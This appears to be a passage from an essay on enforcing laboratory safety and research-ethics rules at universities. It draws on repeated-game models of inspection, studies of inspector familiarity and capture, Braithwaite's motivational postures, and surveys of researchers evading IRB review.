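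More frequent inspection can make up for turnover. Scholz points out that doubling the length of a round lowers a weight of 0.8 to 0.64, since the regulated party waits twice as long for the consequences. The threshold stays the same because all four payoffs double together. Shortening the round raises the weight. For a pair with a 35 percent yearly chance of parting, two inspections a year raise the effective weight per round from 0.62 to 0.79, which makes compliance worthwhile again. The highest yearly chance of parting at which compliance is still worthwhile rises from about 30 percent to about 53 percent. With an inspection only every second year, the weight drops to 0.58 even for the pair with a 20 percent chance of parting, too low for compliance to be worthwhile.

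At Eastern University, this would favor the radiation staff's frequent visits over the biosafety officers' annual ones. Few authorities can inspect as often as the radiation staff did. Scholz quotes Bardach and Kagan's figures of 1,515 sites per inspector at OSHA, 77 in the Food and Drug Administration's food processing division, and 63 at California's milk and dairy inspectorate. OSHA had a reputation for deterrence and the other two for cooperation, as the game would predict, though the agencies differed in many other ways.

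The timing of visits also matters. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, where inspections are usually unannounced but follow a fairly predictable schedule. The homes reduced their efforts after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, and patients' survival fell and rose accordingly. A laboratory that knows its annual inspection comes in October could do the same. Extra visits at fixed dates would shorten the slack period, but some of the improvement might still disappear within a few weeks of each visit.

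### Who stays in a laboratory

The students and postdoctoral researchers who handle many of the hazards are also the most likely to leave. If doctoral students stay for five years and postdocs for two, about a fifth of the students and half of the postdocs leave each year. These lengths of stay are only illustrations, but turnover among postdocs on short appointments could easily exceed the 30 percent limit. Students also tend to know when they are leaving. In the game, a student who knows she is in her last round places no weight on the future, so she gains nothing from the inspector's goodwill.

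The PI usually stays much longer and so is the more natural partner for a safety office. But the PI may rarely be at the bench, and the office can influence work there through the PI only if a student's violation has consequences for the PI. The PI then has to get each new student to comply, which is another repeated game with its own turnover. PIs also move, as the UCLA professor had done shortly before his inspection.

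Scholz assumes that firms sometimes copy the strategies of more successful competitors, and new students in a laboratory probably copy the people at the next bench. If those people wear lab coats, the habit may continue after everyone who remembers why the inspector insisted on it has left, and bad habits can persist in the same way.

Safety staff change jobs too, and a university may rotate them on purpose. The studies of inspector familiarity described below come from factories and restaurants, and none measured turnover among laboratory workers or safety officers. We therefore know roughly how much turnover would matter in the game, but not how close a typical university is to the limit.

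#### Records and reputation in place of memory

Scholz's players are organizations, which can outlast their staff. Tit-for-tat also requires little memory, because the enforcer needs to know only what the other side did last time. A short inspection record is enough, provided the office files it under the laboratory's name so that it can still be found after the student who caused the problem leaves. The next inspector has to read the record and act on it, and the researchers have to know that she will, since they respond to what they expect. An office with excellent files could still lose the benefit if every new inspector arrives asking basic questions about last year's violations.

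Informal concessions are harder to pass on to a successor. In Scholz's California case, the firm sent the agency formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss the letters only unofficially, by telephone. If those officials had left, a successor could have demanded the scrubber without contradicting anything the agency had put in writing, leaving the firm with the sucker's payoff. A researcher who has agreed on a sensible exception with one safety officer runs the same risk when that officer leaves. A handover should therefore cover what the office has accepted as well as what it has found wrong.

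According to Scholz, inspectors also judge a firm's willingness to cooperate partly from their impressions of its managers' attitudes and competence and the general state of the place. Many of these impressions are hard to write down, and some may be unfair, in which case a new inspector could be right to start afresh.

An enforcer's reputation can influence people she has never dealt with. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when a regulator fined one plant, other plants in the same jurisdiction responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. They concluded that plants watch what happens to their neighbors and that a single fine makes the regulator more credible with all of them. A university could get a similar effect from sanctioning one laboratory, but only if other laboratories hear about it. If the university handles the matter privately, the lesson may be lost when the people involved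 leave.

### What familiarity does to an inspector

Long acquaintance has advantages. Scholz expects firms to tell an agency about new hazards that no rule covers if they think the agency will help solve the problem instead of writing another rule. A familiar inspector also works faster, according to managers at several auditing companies who spoke to Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) for *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of the private auditors who check factories for multinational brands.

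But the conditions that help cooperation to develop also help capture, in which the enforcer comes to serve the interests of the people she oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite take this as the central problem of the game. They return to the survey of 96 Australian agencies by Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found less prosecution where:

- the agency regulated few companies
- those companies belonged to a single industry
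- the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same companies
- many inspectors had previously worked in the industry.

Each of these makes another meeting more likely, so the pattern could equally reflect successful cooperation or capture, and the survey data cannot distinguish the two. Corruption also appeared more likely in the survey where an agency combined close relationships with regular sanctions, presumably because an inspector who can punish can take bribes not to. Ayres and Braithwaite call the data behind that finding highly speculative.

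An honest inspector can still be too trusting. Many of the OSHA inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed could recall at least one firm that had cooperated and then cheated once inspections became casual.

#### The evidence on returning inspectors

Short and colleagues analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked emergency exits. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 percent fewer violations, or 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find less, so factories improving over time probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. They could not determine why returning auditors reported less.

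The effect of familiarity is fairly small. Teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, so who paid appears to matter about twice as much as familiarity. At Eastern, departments paid for radiation and biosafety services. If the factory results carry over, rotating the inspectors there would not have fixed the larger problem, which was the source of the money.

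Unlike familiarity with the site, experience in the job tended to go with more reported violations, though each additional year added less. Teams with more training in auditing skills also reported more. A university that rotates its inspectors should therefore try to move experienced people between laboratories and avoid losing them to other employers. Inspectors can also be cooperative without being lax. In a separate paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring program signaled a cooperative approach and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true.

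The gap is much larger in *A Tale of Repetition*, which used records of Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than returning ones. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, a new inspector still reported 13 to 18 percent more than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

The study ruled out capture as the explanation and favored two others. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, and inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit than on later ones. Neither explanation requires anyone to be friendly or dishonest. The first involves some real compliance, although a laboratory that concentrates on waste labels because its inspector cares about them may neglect its gas cylinders. The second suggests that rotating inspectors every five years would achieve little,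 because their attention has already declined by the second visit.

#### How much sympathy is too much

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the enforcer values. A captured inspector weighs the regulated party's payoffs as well as her own. Suppose her own payoffs are 5 for being strict with a compliant laboratory, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for punishing an evader and 0 for letting an evader off. An impartial inspector punishes evasion, since 1 is better than 0. But the evading laboratory receives 5 if she is lenient. If she gives the laboratory's interests 20 percent of the weight, leniency is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 to her, the same as punishment. If she gives them any more weight, she prefers to overlook the evasion, and tit-for-tat no longer carries a threat of punishment.

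Some sympathy can be useful, because an inspector who cares about the burden she imposes will be less tempted to make pointless demands of people who already comply. With these payoffs, that temptation disappears when she gives the laboratory's interests 40 percent of the weight, but she stops punishing evaders at a much lower weight. Ayres and Braithwaite show that with other payoffs, an inspector can become more reasonable before she becomes too lenient. It is therefore hard to say in general how close an inspector should be to the people she inspects.

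The usual safeguard against capture is to rotate inspectors. But if a different person comes every year and nobody passes on what happened, q equals 1 and the researcher has no reason to earn the inspector's goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism partly to avoid this trade-off, since a third party could watch for capture while the same inspector stayed on.

A safety office could also divide the work. A coordinator would stay in each department to advise researchers, while a different inspector each year would receive the laboratory's file and carry out the formal inspection. None of the studies above tested that arrangement. Adding one newcomer to a familiar team would be cheaper, but the factory study does not support this, because it counted a team as familiar if even one member had been there before.

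### Where the game stops fitting

The game assumes that the enforcer learns after each round whether the other side complied. Scholz deals with imperfect detection by defining a round as the time the enforcer needs to find out. If an inspector who visits yearly typically needs two visits to notice a violation, the result is the same as inspecting every two years, and the pair with a 20 percent chance of parting fails the test. An agency can respond by permanently refusing leniency to anyone with too many recorded violations. This makes occasional cheating riskier, but it leaves those already blacklisted with no reason to reform.

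Detection depends partly on the inspector's schedule. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that food safety inspectors across the United States would cite about 241,000 more violations a year if their schedules stopped eroding their scrutiny and if an effect that increases scrutiny from one establishment to another doubled. This is a projection, and the second condition is generous. Still, a restaurant owner who escapes a citation because of when the visit falls in the inspector's schedule learns nothing useful about the consequences of evading the rules.

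Repeated dealings also usually involve more than two players. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, notes that industry associations can matter more than single firms, because firms often follow their advice on whether to cooperate. Scholz considers what happens if firms resist together. An agency may be tempted to use the time it saves on cooperative firms to inspect them more closely, until they comply fully and still face the scrutiny meant for evaders. The firms would then do better as a group if they all stopped cooperating, though each has a reason to let the others take the risk. Faculty in one department, who meet regularly and share a department head, may find joint resistance easier than competing firms do.

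In a laboratory, the PI may receive the warning for a student's evasion. A PI who did not know about the violation may see strict treatment as punishment for complying, and respond accordingly.

Braithwaite observes that Scholz's game implies that the players have equal power, which an inspector and a tenured professor do not have. Scholz's pollution example shows how this could matter. Being strict removes 25 more tons a year than being lenient, whatever the firm does. If leniency brings the agency political support that it values as much as 26 tons, it will always be lenient, and the firm will evade in every round. A safety officer whose manager listens to professors' complaints may be in a similar position. More frequent visits and better records would not help her, because the professor does not expect her ever to be strict. Someone senior to the professor would first have to make it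 safe for her to be strict.

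## How researchers regard the people who check them

In Scholz's game, a researcher complies if the payoffs make it worthwhile. But two professors with the same payoffs can react differently to the same request, because one accepts that a safety office or committee has a right to make it and the other doesn't. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite calls a person's stance towards an authority a motivational posture. In *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model*, Braithwaite and Job trace the idea to studies from 1994 and 1995, including the nursing home study by Valerie Braithwaite, John Braithwaite and others. A task force then used the idea, along with responsive regulation, to design the Australian Taxation Office's approach to compliance.

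### The five postures

Authorities make demands, and people can find that threatening. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, in *Taxation threat, motivational postures, and responsive regulation*, propose that people keep some social distance from the authority and explain that distance in a way that protects them from its disapproval. The five postures are:

- Commitment: the person believes in what the authority is trying to do and feels obliged to help.
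- Capitulation: the person accepts the authority's power and goes along with it, without necessarily caring about its goals.
- Resistance: the person doubts that the authority will act fairly and pushes back.
- Disengagement: the person has stopped caring what the authority wants and keeps away from it.
- Game-playing: the person treats the rules as something to bend to their own purposes.

The early research combined surveys, interviews and observation of regulators at work. The later tax surveys asked people how far they agreed with statements about paying tax and about the tax office, and scored each person on every posture instead of assigning a single label. Separate scores matter because a person can hold more than one posture. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that small business owners in New Zealand could do so, and that they cooperated or defied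 depending on the circumstances.

A posture is an attitude toward the authority, so it can differ from the person's opinion of a particular rule. A PI may think that lab coats are sensible and still resent the office that insists on them. A posture can also differ from how well the laboratory complies. A disengaged PI may pass every inspection because the lab manager is careful, and a committed PI may fail because nobody has repaired the fume hood.

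Suppose an institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) tells a principal investigator to rewrite a protocol because it does not explain how the laboratory will check mice for pain after surgery. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) recommends that tax authorities treat people respectfully, attend to resistance, fix faulty processes, and explain fully why they disapprove of non-compliance. The table applies similar advice to this case.

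| Posture | What the PI might do | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Adds the checks and asks whether her other protocols need them | Thank her and approve the new version quickly |
| Capitulation | Pastes in whatever wording the committee suggests | Explain what the checks are for, so that the laboratory actually does them |
| Resistance | Replies that the committee approved the same surgery for a colleague without extra checks | Hear the objection, correct any inconsistency and explain the decision |
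| Disengagement | Forwards the letter to a postdoc without reading it | Talk to the PI in person and withhold approval until she deals with it |
| Game-playing | Relabels the surgery as a pilot study in the hope of avoiding the requirement | State that the requirement covers pilot studies, and escalate if she evades it again |

A safety office usually has no approval to withhold, so a PI who ignores its letter can carry on until someone takes further action.

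### Two kinds of defiance

*Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2009) draws on several data sets collected over five years to distinguish resistant from dismissive defiance. A resistant person objects to an authority's rules or how it administers them, and wants it to change. A dismissive person objects to the authority having any power over them. Braithwaite classes the resistance posture as resistant defiance, and disengagement and game-playing as dismissive defiance.

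A resistant researcher needs a say in the decision. She may still dislike the outcome, but a respectful process gives her much of what she asked for. A PI who complains about inconsistent approvals should get a hearing, and the committee may learn that she is right.

Consultation does much less for a dismissive person, who does not want a better-run committee. According to Valerie Braithwaite, the conflict ends when both sides settle which freedoms the individual must give up and which the institution must respect. In the mouse case, the committee could tell the PI that it decides how much pain the animals may suffer and she decides what scientific question to ask. She may still dislike the committee, but she would have less reason to fear that every letter is the start of an attempt to control her research.

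People can move from resistance to dismissal. Braithwaite's example is a 2005 television interview with a Muslim cleric about Australia's new anti-terrorism laws. He first criticized police raids and insisted that he obeyed Australian law. As the interviewer pressed him, he spoke of injustice as a sickness that could destroy a society. Braithwaite sees this as a shift from criticizing one law to criticizing the whole system of government, though she notes that he was presumably describing other people's views. One interview is weak evidence, but a professor who sends a committee detailed objections and gets form letters back could plausibly stop reading its mail eventually.

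### Threat, ally or obstacle

Postures describe individuals, but a person's job also affects how they see inspectors. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) combines fieldwork from a Canadian factory, American truck stops and university laboratories. Gray worked in the factory for five months. The interviews covered 210 people at the factory, 158 truck drivers and 281 people in universities.

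They found that people saw regulators in one of three ways: as a threat who looks for violations to punish, as an ally who helps solve problems, or as an obstacle who does not understand the work. These views seemed to vary with the person's expertise, their autonomy, and how often they dealt with regulators. In universities, the pattern looked like this:

| Position | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | Usual view |
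|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| Postdocs | High | Medium to high | Low | Obstacle or threat |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Any of the three |
| Undergraduates | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
| Technicians | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
| Central EHS staff | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

University researchers counted the university's own safety staff as "regulators", along with government inspectors. When the safety staff described regulators, they meant outside agencies such as the EPA.

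Fear of inspectors can create hazards. Before semiannual inspections, laboratory workers sometimes cleaned up so frantically that they poured incompatible chemicals into the same container, producing noxious fumes and occasionally small explosions. A technician who fears for her job may do what the inspector wants to see without asking how to do it safely.

Faculty worried less about punishment and were more inclined to think the rules made no sense. One scientist reasonably asked what "capped" meant, since a tightly capped acid could explode, and whether a laboratory with 72 of its 75 jars capped was in compliance. An inspector who could answer such questions might seem more like an ally, but Gray and Silbey found that many scientists who called regulators incompetent had hardly ever met one.

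Contact had a clearer effect on the people at Eastern University who dealt with the EPA. The university's compliance managers met the agency's lawyers more often than the settlement required. They asked, for example, whether an inventory of chemicals and a program to promote less toxic solvents would count as preventing pollution. They came to see the lawyers as allies, and the two groups traded complaints about difficult colleagues. The university's attorney seldom spoke to the EPA outside the required meetings, knew little about laboratory hazards, and remained hostile until the end, which exasperated an EPA attorney.

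This does not prove that contact creates trust. The managers may have sought more meetings because they already found the EPA helpful, and an attorney's job is partly to expect the worst from the other side. Within the university, safety staff were the only group with frequent contact, so the effect of contact is hard to separate from the effect of their job. Gray and Silbey did observe that some students and postdocs who regularly met inspectors formed alliances with them, while others in the same positions did not.

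They also treat the link between these views and compliance as a hypothesis, and warn against using their categories to pick out likely offenders. A safety office that assumed professors were obstructive would probably find some evidence of it, partly because professors who notice the assumption may cooperate less.

### Tenure, money and violations

Inspection records allow a more direct look at rank. Between 2006 and 2010, safety coordinators at a major research university in the eastern United States recorded 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories. Tenured PIs ran 182 of the laboratories and untenured PIs ran the other 54. Each laboratory kept the same inspection team throughout, and all the teams used the same form.

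In the records, laboratories with tenured PIs had 2.3 more violations than those with untenured PIs. The gap was 2.9 after the researchers adjusted for laboratory size, department, publications and other characteristics of the PI. The violations appear to be yearly counts, with an overall average of at least four, so the gap is fairly large.

Better-funded laboratories also tended to have more violations. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, doubling a PI's research funds was associated with about half an additional violation. Laboratories in the top quarter for funding had significantly more violations than those below the median. When the researchers followed individual laboratories over time, violations tended to rise with funding, but the result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). They considered their hypothesis confirmed, which seems to overstate the evidence.

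These results may have another explanation. The analysis adjusted for how many people worked in a laboratory, but not for how much hazardous work they did, and a richer laboratory may have more chemicals and equipment for an inspector to find fault with. The tenure result comes from comparing different people, so it does not show that professors become careless once they have tenure. The count also included everything from an untidy bench to a faulty fume hood.

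The researchers also conducted 105 interviews with safety staff, which suggest that some senior PIs avoided dealing with findings by denying that the rule had anything to do with safety, disputing that a particular condition was dangerous, or handing the matter to a student or lab manager and paying no further attention. One PI who had received the same findings for several years explained that he "didn't think they were important". These accounts come only from the staff, who may have been least charitable about the people who ignored them.

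Persuasion can work on high-status scientists. The PI who had dismissed years of findings began asking questions after his department's safety committee stepped in, and his laboratory improved, although the coordinator still had to prod him. Another coordinator got a department head through his overdue online training by sitting beside him for two hours, during which he suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Written reports had failed with both men because they felt free to ignore the sender.

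Threats of closure also worked. A laboratory that failed repeated inspections received a third letter threatening to close it, and that letter always got a positive response. Staff did not describe using small penalties, so the study does not show whether they would work. A well-funded PI might not notice a small fine, but could well mind losing access to shared equipment for a week.

Universities may also make disengagement easier. Gray and Silbey report that when a star professor's laboratory failed an inspection, staff would often fix the problems themselves instead of insisting that the professor do it. This protects the students who work there, but it also lets a professor ignore an inspection report and still have the problems fixed.

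### Biologists and chemists

Eastern's biology and chemistry departments occupied adjoining buildings and together produced about 70 percent of the campus's hazardous waste, and Silbey expected them to behave alike. Their professors were equally senior but reacted differently to the same safety system, so rank cannot explain the difference.

The biologists saw safety rules as an outside demand that took students away from research. At one meeting, a biologist asked, "Why don't we just tell them that we don't want to do this?" Her colleagues laughed because it had not occurred to them that they could refuse. The chemists replied that they already did safety work and did it better. A faculty member and a graduate student from their department inspected every research group twice a year without warning.

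The two departments also disagreed about whom their safety coordinators should answer to. The biologists wanted someone from the central administration, because a department employee could hardly tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dangerous. The chemists wanted one of their own, who would understand chemistry and keep the "environmental police" out. The university compromised by pairing each coordinator with someone in the central office. Biology's coordinator was handling crises comfortably by her second month. Chemistry's first coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy with her lack of authority.

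Silbey explains the difference partly through history. For centuries, chemists have built laboratories to withstand fire and fumes, and they have long worked closely with industry. Molecular biology is much younger, and its industry grew up when hostility to government regulation was common. How daily work is organized also matters. Biology laboratories usually have permanent managers and technicians who can take over safety duties, while chemistry laboratories depend on students and postdocs who come and go.

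In Braithwaite's terms, the chemists were committed to safety but resisted the safety office. The biologists cared less about the rules but were willing to capitulate, and even asked for an enforcer with power over their own colleagues. Both groups eventually complied. Silbey notes exceptions in each department, but the comparison shows that an office could badly misjudge people's concern for safety if it went by how warmly they welcomed its inspectors.

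### Reading a posture from the outside

Braithwaite and colleagues recommend that tax authorities identify people's postures, find out the reasons for them, and adapt their response. Surveyors can ask people what they think, ideally with a promise of confidentiality, but a safety officer has to infer it from how people treat her. A PI who doesn't answer a letter may be disengaged, or he may be well disposed but overworked, and one who answers politely may just want her to go away.

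People also have reasons to disguise their motives. If a posture includes a story that protects the person from disapproval, then what a PI tells the committee is partly self-defense. Valerie Braithwaite concedes that resistant and dismissive defiance are easier to separate in theory than in practice. As an example of authorities confusing the two, she cites reports that American officials used anti-terrorism laws to monitor and detain peace protesters.

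Eastern's biologists dropped their opposition once the administration promised to pay for new safety staff, so they may have objected mostly to the work. Their early complaints had sounded like a rejection of regulation. An office that mistook the biologists for dismissive and started with threats might have made them hostile.

Finding out what the person objects to is therefore a safer first step. If a PI says that a form asks for the same information three times, the office can fix the form and see whether the PI fills it in. A PI who does was probably objecting to the form itself. One who immediately finds another reason to refuse may be dismissive, though the new reason might also be a good one. This takes longer than assigning a posture after one conversation, and it should not delay precautions where someone could get hurt.

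Treatment and postures probably affect each other. In *The threat of taxation*, Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart propose a model of why enforcement can make people less willing to comply later. Tan and Braithwaite found that taxpayers who considered the authority trustworthy and fair generally felt less distant from it. But someone who already dislikes an authority may judge the same treatment more harshly, so a survey like this cannot easily establish which came first. A better test would randomly assign some laboratories to a new style of inspection and measure their postures and violations before and after.

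## Enforcing rules to the letter, and the workarounds it produces

An inspector who enforces rules to the letter would record three violations in the laboratory with 72 of its 75 jars capped, even if one of the open jars held an acid that could burst a tight cap and was therefore safer left open. After a few such visits, even a researcher who cares about safety may decide that she has little to teach him.

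*Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) is the best-known account of this kind of regulatory unreasonableness. It draws heavily on interviews with inspectors and the managers they inspected.

### How a sensible rule becomes unreasonable

A rule can be worth having across an industry but pointless at a particular site. Suppose every raised platform must have a guard rail, and one factory has a platform that nobody has climbed in years. The rail costs as much there as elsewhere but protects no one. Bardach and Kagan also object to unresponsiveness, meaning that the inspector will not consider the manager's argument for an exception.

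General rules overreach partly because the people who write them cannot foresee the conditions at every site. They also tend to write with the worst firms in mind, since those firms cause the scandals that lead to new laws. The rules then bind firms that were already careful. Bardach and Kagan describe a "regulatory ratchet" in which officials add rules after an accident but rarely remove old ones. An official who repeals a rule gets little credit for the savings and may be blamed for the next accident.

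An inspector could correct for much of this on site if her superiors let her. But legislators who distrust inspectors want them to record every violation. Enforcing the rules to the letter also protects the inspector, because nobody can accuse her of overlooking something if someone gets hurt later. University committees have a similar incentive, especially after the federal government has suspended research at other institutions.

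Managers who were already trying to comply may most resent being held to the letter of the rules. They stop doing more than the rules require, tell the inspector less and contest citations they would once have accepted. The inspector sees only that they have become difficult, which seems to confirm that she needs to be strict.

Bardach and Kagan's good inspector knows the work well enough to tell a serious hazard from a trivial one. She listens to explanations, gives reasons for what she asks, and allows extra time for minor problems or lets them go. In return, she expects the manager to deal with the serious hazards, including some that no rule covers. She also recognizes false excuses and is willing to use her powers. An inspector without these skills may waive the wrong rule.

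Interviews are a good way to learn why managers resent inspectors, but they can't show how often the resentment makes a workplace more dangerous.

Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, distinguishes believing in a rule from believing in its purpose. A truck driver may take every rest break the law requires and still think he can drive well after a night of partying. He accepts the rule but not its purpose, and he is dangerous. A firm that accepts the purpose but rejects the rule may find a better way to achieve that purpose. An inspector who checks only the rule would pass the driver and cite the firm.

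### How an office loses information

A research committee depends on researchers to tell it what they are doing, so it has more to lose from their resentment than an inspector who can check for herself. Suppose an institutional review board (IRB) requires approval for every change to a study, however small. A psychologist corrects a spelling mistake in a questionnaire, waits three weeks for permission to use the new version, and concludes that the committee cannot distinguish harmless changes from risky ones.

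The next time, she makes a small change without asking. In her next protocol she describes the questionnaire as "items about mood", which is vague enough to cover almost anything. She used to argue with the committee and now she avoids it, a shift from resistance to disengagement. Eventually she adds a question about suicidal thoughts without considering what she would do if a participant answered yes. The committee would have asked her about this, but it never hears about the change.

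To illustrate what is at stake for the committee, suppose a research group makes 40 changes a year, two of which increase the risk to participants, and each request takes two hours.

| The committee's rule | Requests the group sends | Hours spent | Risky changes the committee hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every change, and the group obeys | 40 | 80 | Both |
| Report every change, and the group sends what it finds convenient | 10 | 20 | Perhaps neither |
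| Report changes that could affect participants | 6 | 12 | Probably both |

The strict rule gives the committee the most information only if people follow it. The narrower rule relies on the group to recognize a risky change, and an inexperienced or careless group might miss it.

Real committees have made demands as hard to defend as the one about the spelling mistake. *The shell game* recounts how Kenneth Getz wrote an educational brochure on the risks and benefits of clinical trials in general, without mentioning any particular study. An IRB objected to his discussion of how participants hope to benefit and told him that the word "hope" was coercive. The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, uses "coercion" only for an overt threat of harm.

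Spellecy and May (2012) list other common complaints. Some consent forms are so long and detailed that they hinder informed consent. Some committees ask for design changes unrelated to safety, which can spoil a trial running at several hospitals if only one makes them. These complaints show that rules sometimes fit the work badly, but not that anyone evaded review in response.

### What the surveys measured

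#### Time

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, has repeatedly surveyed scientists with federal grants. It invited 23,325 principal investigators and co-investigators to take the first survey, and 6,081 responded (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). The second survey had more than 13,000 respondents from 99 institutions (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014, *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*).

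According to a National Academies presentation, researchers in both surveys said that administrative requirements took up 42.3 percent of their research time, or nearly 13 hours of a 30-hour week of federally funded research. The share does not seem to have fallen since. In a later survey, the figure for investigators at Virginia Commonwealth University was 44.6 percent, which a presentation at the university describes as comparable to the overall result (VCU 2020).

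Safety and ethics rules account for only part of this time, because the total also includes work such as writing proposals and progress reports. Only about 26 percent of the people invited responded to each of the first two surveys, and those with the most paperwork may have been the keenest to answer. Respondents also estimated the percentages from memory. Still, researchers clearly find the burden heavy, and a safety officer who asks for another form is adding to other paperwork that she may never see.

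*Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*, a 2025 National Academies report, gives options for reducing this work, including getting agencies to adopt the same requirements and setting them according to a project's risk. Matching requirements to risk is close to what Bardach and Kagan's good inspector does on site, except that the rule writers would make the judgment in advance.

#### Unfair treatment

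The psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher think that how IRBs treat people matters more than how much time they take. In *The IRB paradox* (Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, 2005), they argue that investigators who feel unjustly treated may deceive their IRBs, which will rarely find out. They base this claim on organizational justice theory, which predicts more misconduct among people who consider a system unfair.

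In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), a trade press article, Keith-Spiegel describes a survey that asked a large national sample of federally funded investigators what they wanted from an IRB. Several aspects of fair treatment ranked above protecting research participants, which came seventh. She also gave researchers a story about an investigator who committed misconduct after an IRB turned him down. Readers disapproved of what he did but sympathized with him much more if the IRB had treated him unfairly. Their sympathy for a fictional colleague doesn't show that they would break the rules themselves.

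In 2002, Brian Martinson and his colleagues asked 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career researchers with funding from the National Institutes of Health about their own conduct, and 3,247 replied. *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (Martinson, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) found that self-reported misbehavior was more common among scientists who felt they were getting less than they deserved and among those who thought the procedures were unfair.

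The same group of researchers found a similar pattern in a later survey, mailed in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 randomly selected faculty at 50 universities. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* covers fairness in departments, universities and regulatory bodies, and reports that fair treatment was associated with better self-reported behavior.

These results support only part of the argument about strict enforcement. Scientists who cut corners may call the system unfair to excuse themselves. Others may be angry about grants or promotions and have no complaint about an IRB. An office can also enforce every rule to the letter while treating people courteously and consistently, so a link between unfairness and misconduct is not by itself evidence against strict enforcement.

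#### Evasion

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher describe investigators who evaded IRB oversight. One collected most of her data as ordinary classroom assignments, then asked the IRB for permission to use data that already existed. Another wrote long, dull protocols and left out whatever he thought the committee might object to. A third did not submit his studies. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), another trade-press article, describes an investigator who routinely began collecting data before the approval arrived, and one who, after two failed appeals, submitted a paper based on invented data and claimed that his procedures met the IRB's requirements.

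Nobody can calculate a rate of evasion from these stories. Koocher said more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires went out and roughly 400 to 600 people replied. Some of them also phoned with stories, and the published examples are adapted from such accounts. People with a grievance were probably more likely to get in touch. Keith-Spiegel thinks the more extreme evasions are less common in biomedical research.

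Martinson's 2002 survey comes closer to a measurement. In its first report, published in *Nature* in 2005, 7.6 percent of respondents admitted circumventing minor aspects of human-subjects requirements in the previous three years, and 0.3 percent admitted ignoring major ones. The true rates could be higher, because people underreport misconduct even in anonymous surveys and some respondents did no research on people.

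A third of respondents in the same survey admitted to at least one serious misbehavior, but most of this had little to do with avoiding review. In *Do Researchers Learn to Overlook Misbehavior?*, Heitman, Anestidou and colleagues list poor record keeping, changing a study under pressure from a funder, and dropping data points on a gut feeling among the most common kinds. Citing the one-third figure as evidence that scientists evade their IRBs would be misleading.

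*Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences* reports another survey, which asked faculty what they would do in various situations. On average, they put the chance that they would fail to tell the IRB about a change in their sample at 7 percent, about half the figure for overlooking a collaborator's overbilling.

So evasion of minor requirements is fairly common, and by scientists' own account evasion of major ones is rare. None of these surveys compared strict committees with flexible ones, so we don't know how much of the evasion comes from enforcing rules to the letter. Some researchers would probably skip the paperwork under any committee.

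### The case for strict rules

If inspectors may make exceptions, the most influential people are best placed to get them. At Eastern, safety staff sometimes fixed a star professor's violations for him, and a less prominent scientist could hardly expect the same. A rule without exceptions also protects a junior inspector, who can say she has no power to waive it. A professor then has little reason to pressure her or her manager.

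Review committees face this pressure too. For *Members of the Same Club* (2011), the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. Members sometimes wanted to help, or were competing with, the investigators whose work they reviewed. They often decided for themselves whether to withdraw from a case, and some with a conflict of interest still voted.

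Knowing the investigator can help a committee. One IRB interviewee in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* considered a researcher's track record and integrity the most important thing after the proposal. But a committee that relies on its impression of the investigator may be lenient with a charming colleague and harsh with a newcomer.

Strict rules are also meant to make decisions predictable. Spellecy and May point to wide variation between IRBs reviewing the same protocol, and a researcher who cannot predict what the committee will want may waste weeks on the wrong revisions. However, more detailed rules do not necessarily produce more consistent decisions, and the best evidence for this is Braithwaite's research on nursing homes.

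American nursing homes complained when an inspector cited one home and passed another much like it, so their trade association asked for more specific standards. Consumer groups also wanted them because they thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators worried that inspectors had too much discretion. By 1993 there were more than 500 federal standards, while Australia regulated the same matters with 31 broad ones, such as "freedom from pain".

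Braithwaite's team sent its own inspector into Australian nursing homes alongside the government's inspectors, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely, with reliability coefficients of 0.93 to 0.96. In the best American study, a second team cited only 25 percent of the regulations that the official team had cited. The two studies used different measures, and Braithwaite was judging a system he favored, but the gap is too large to dismiss. He argues that nobody can keep the 500 American standards in mind, so each inspector checks a different selection.

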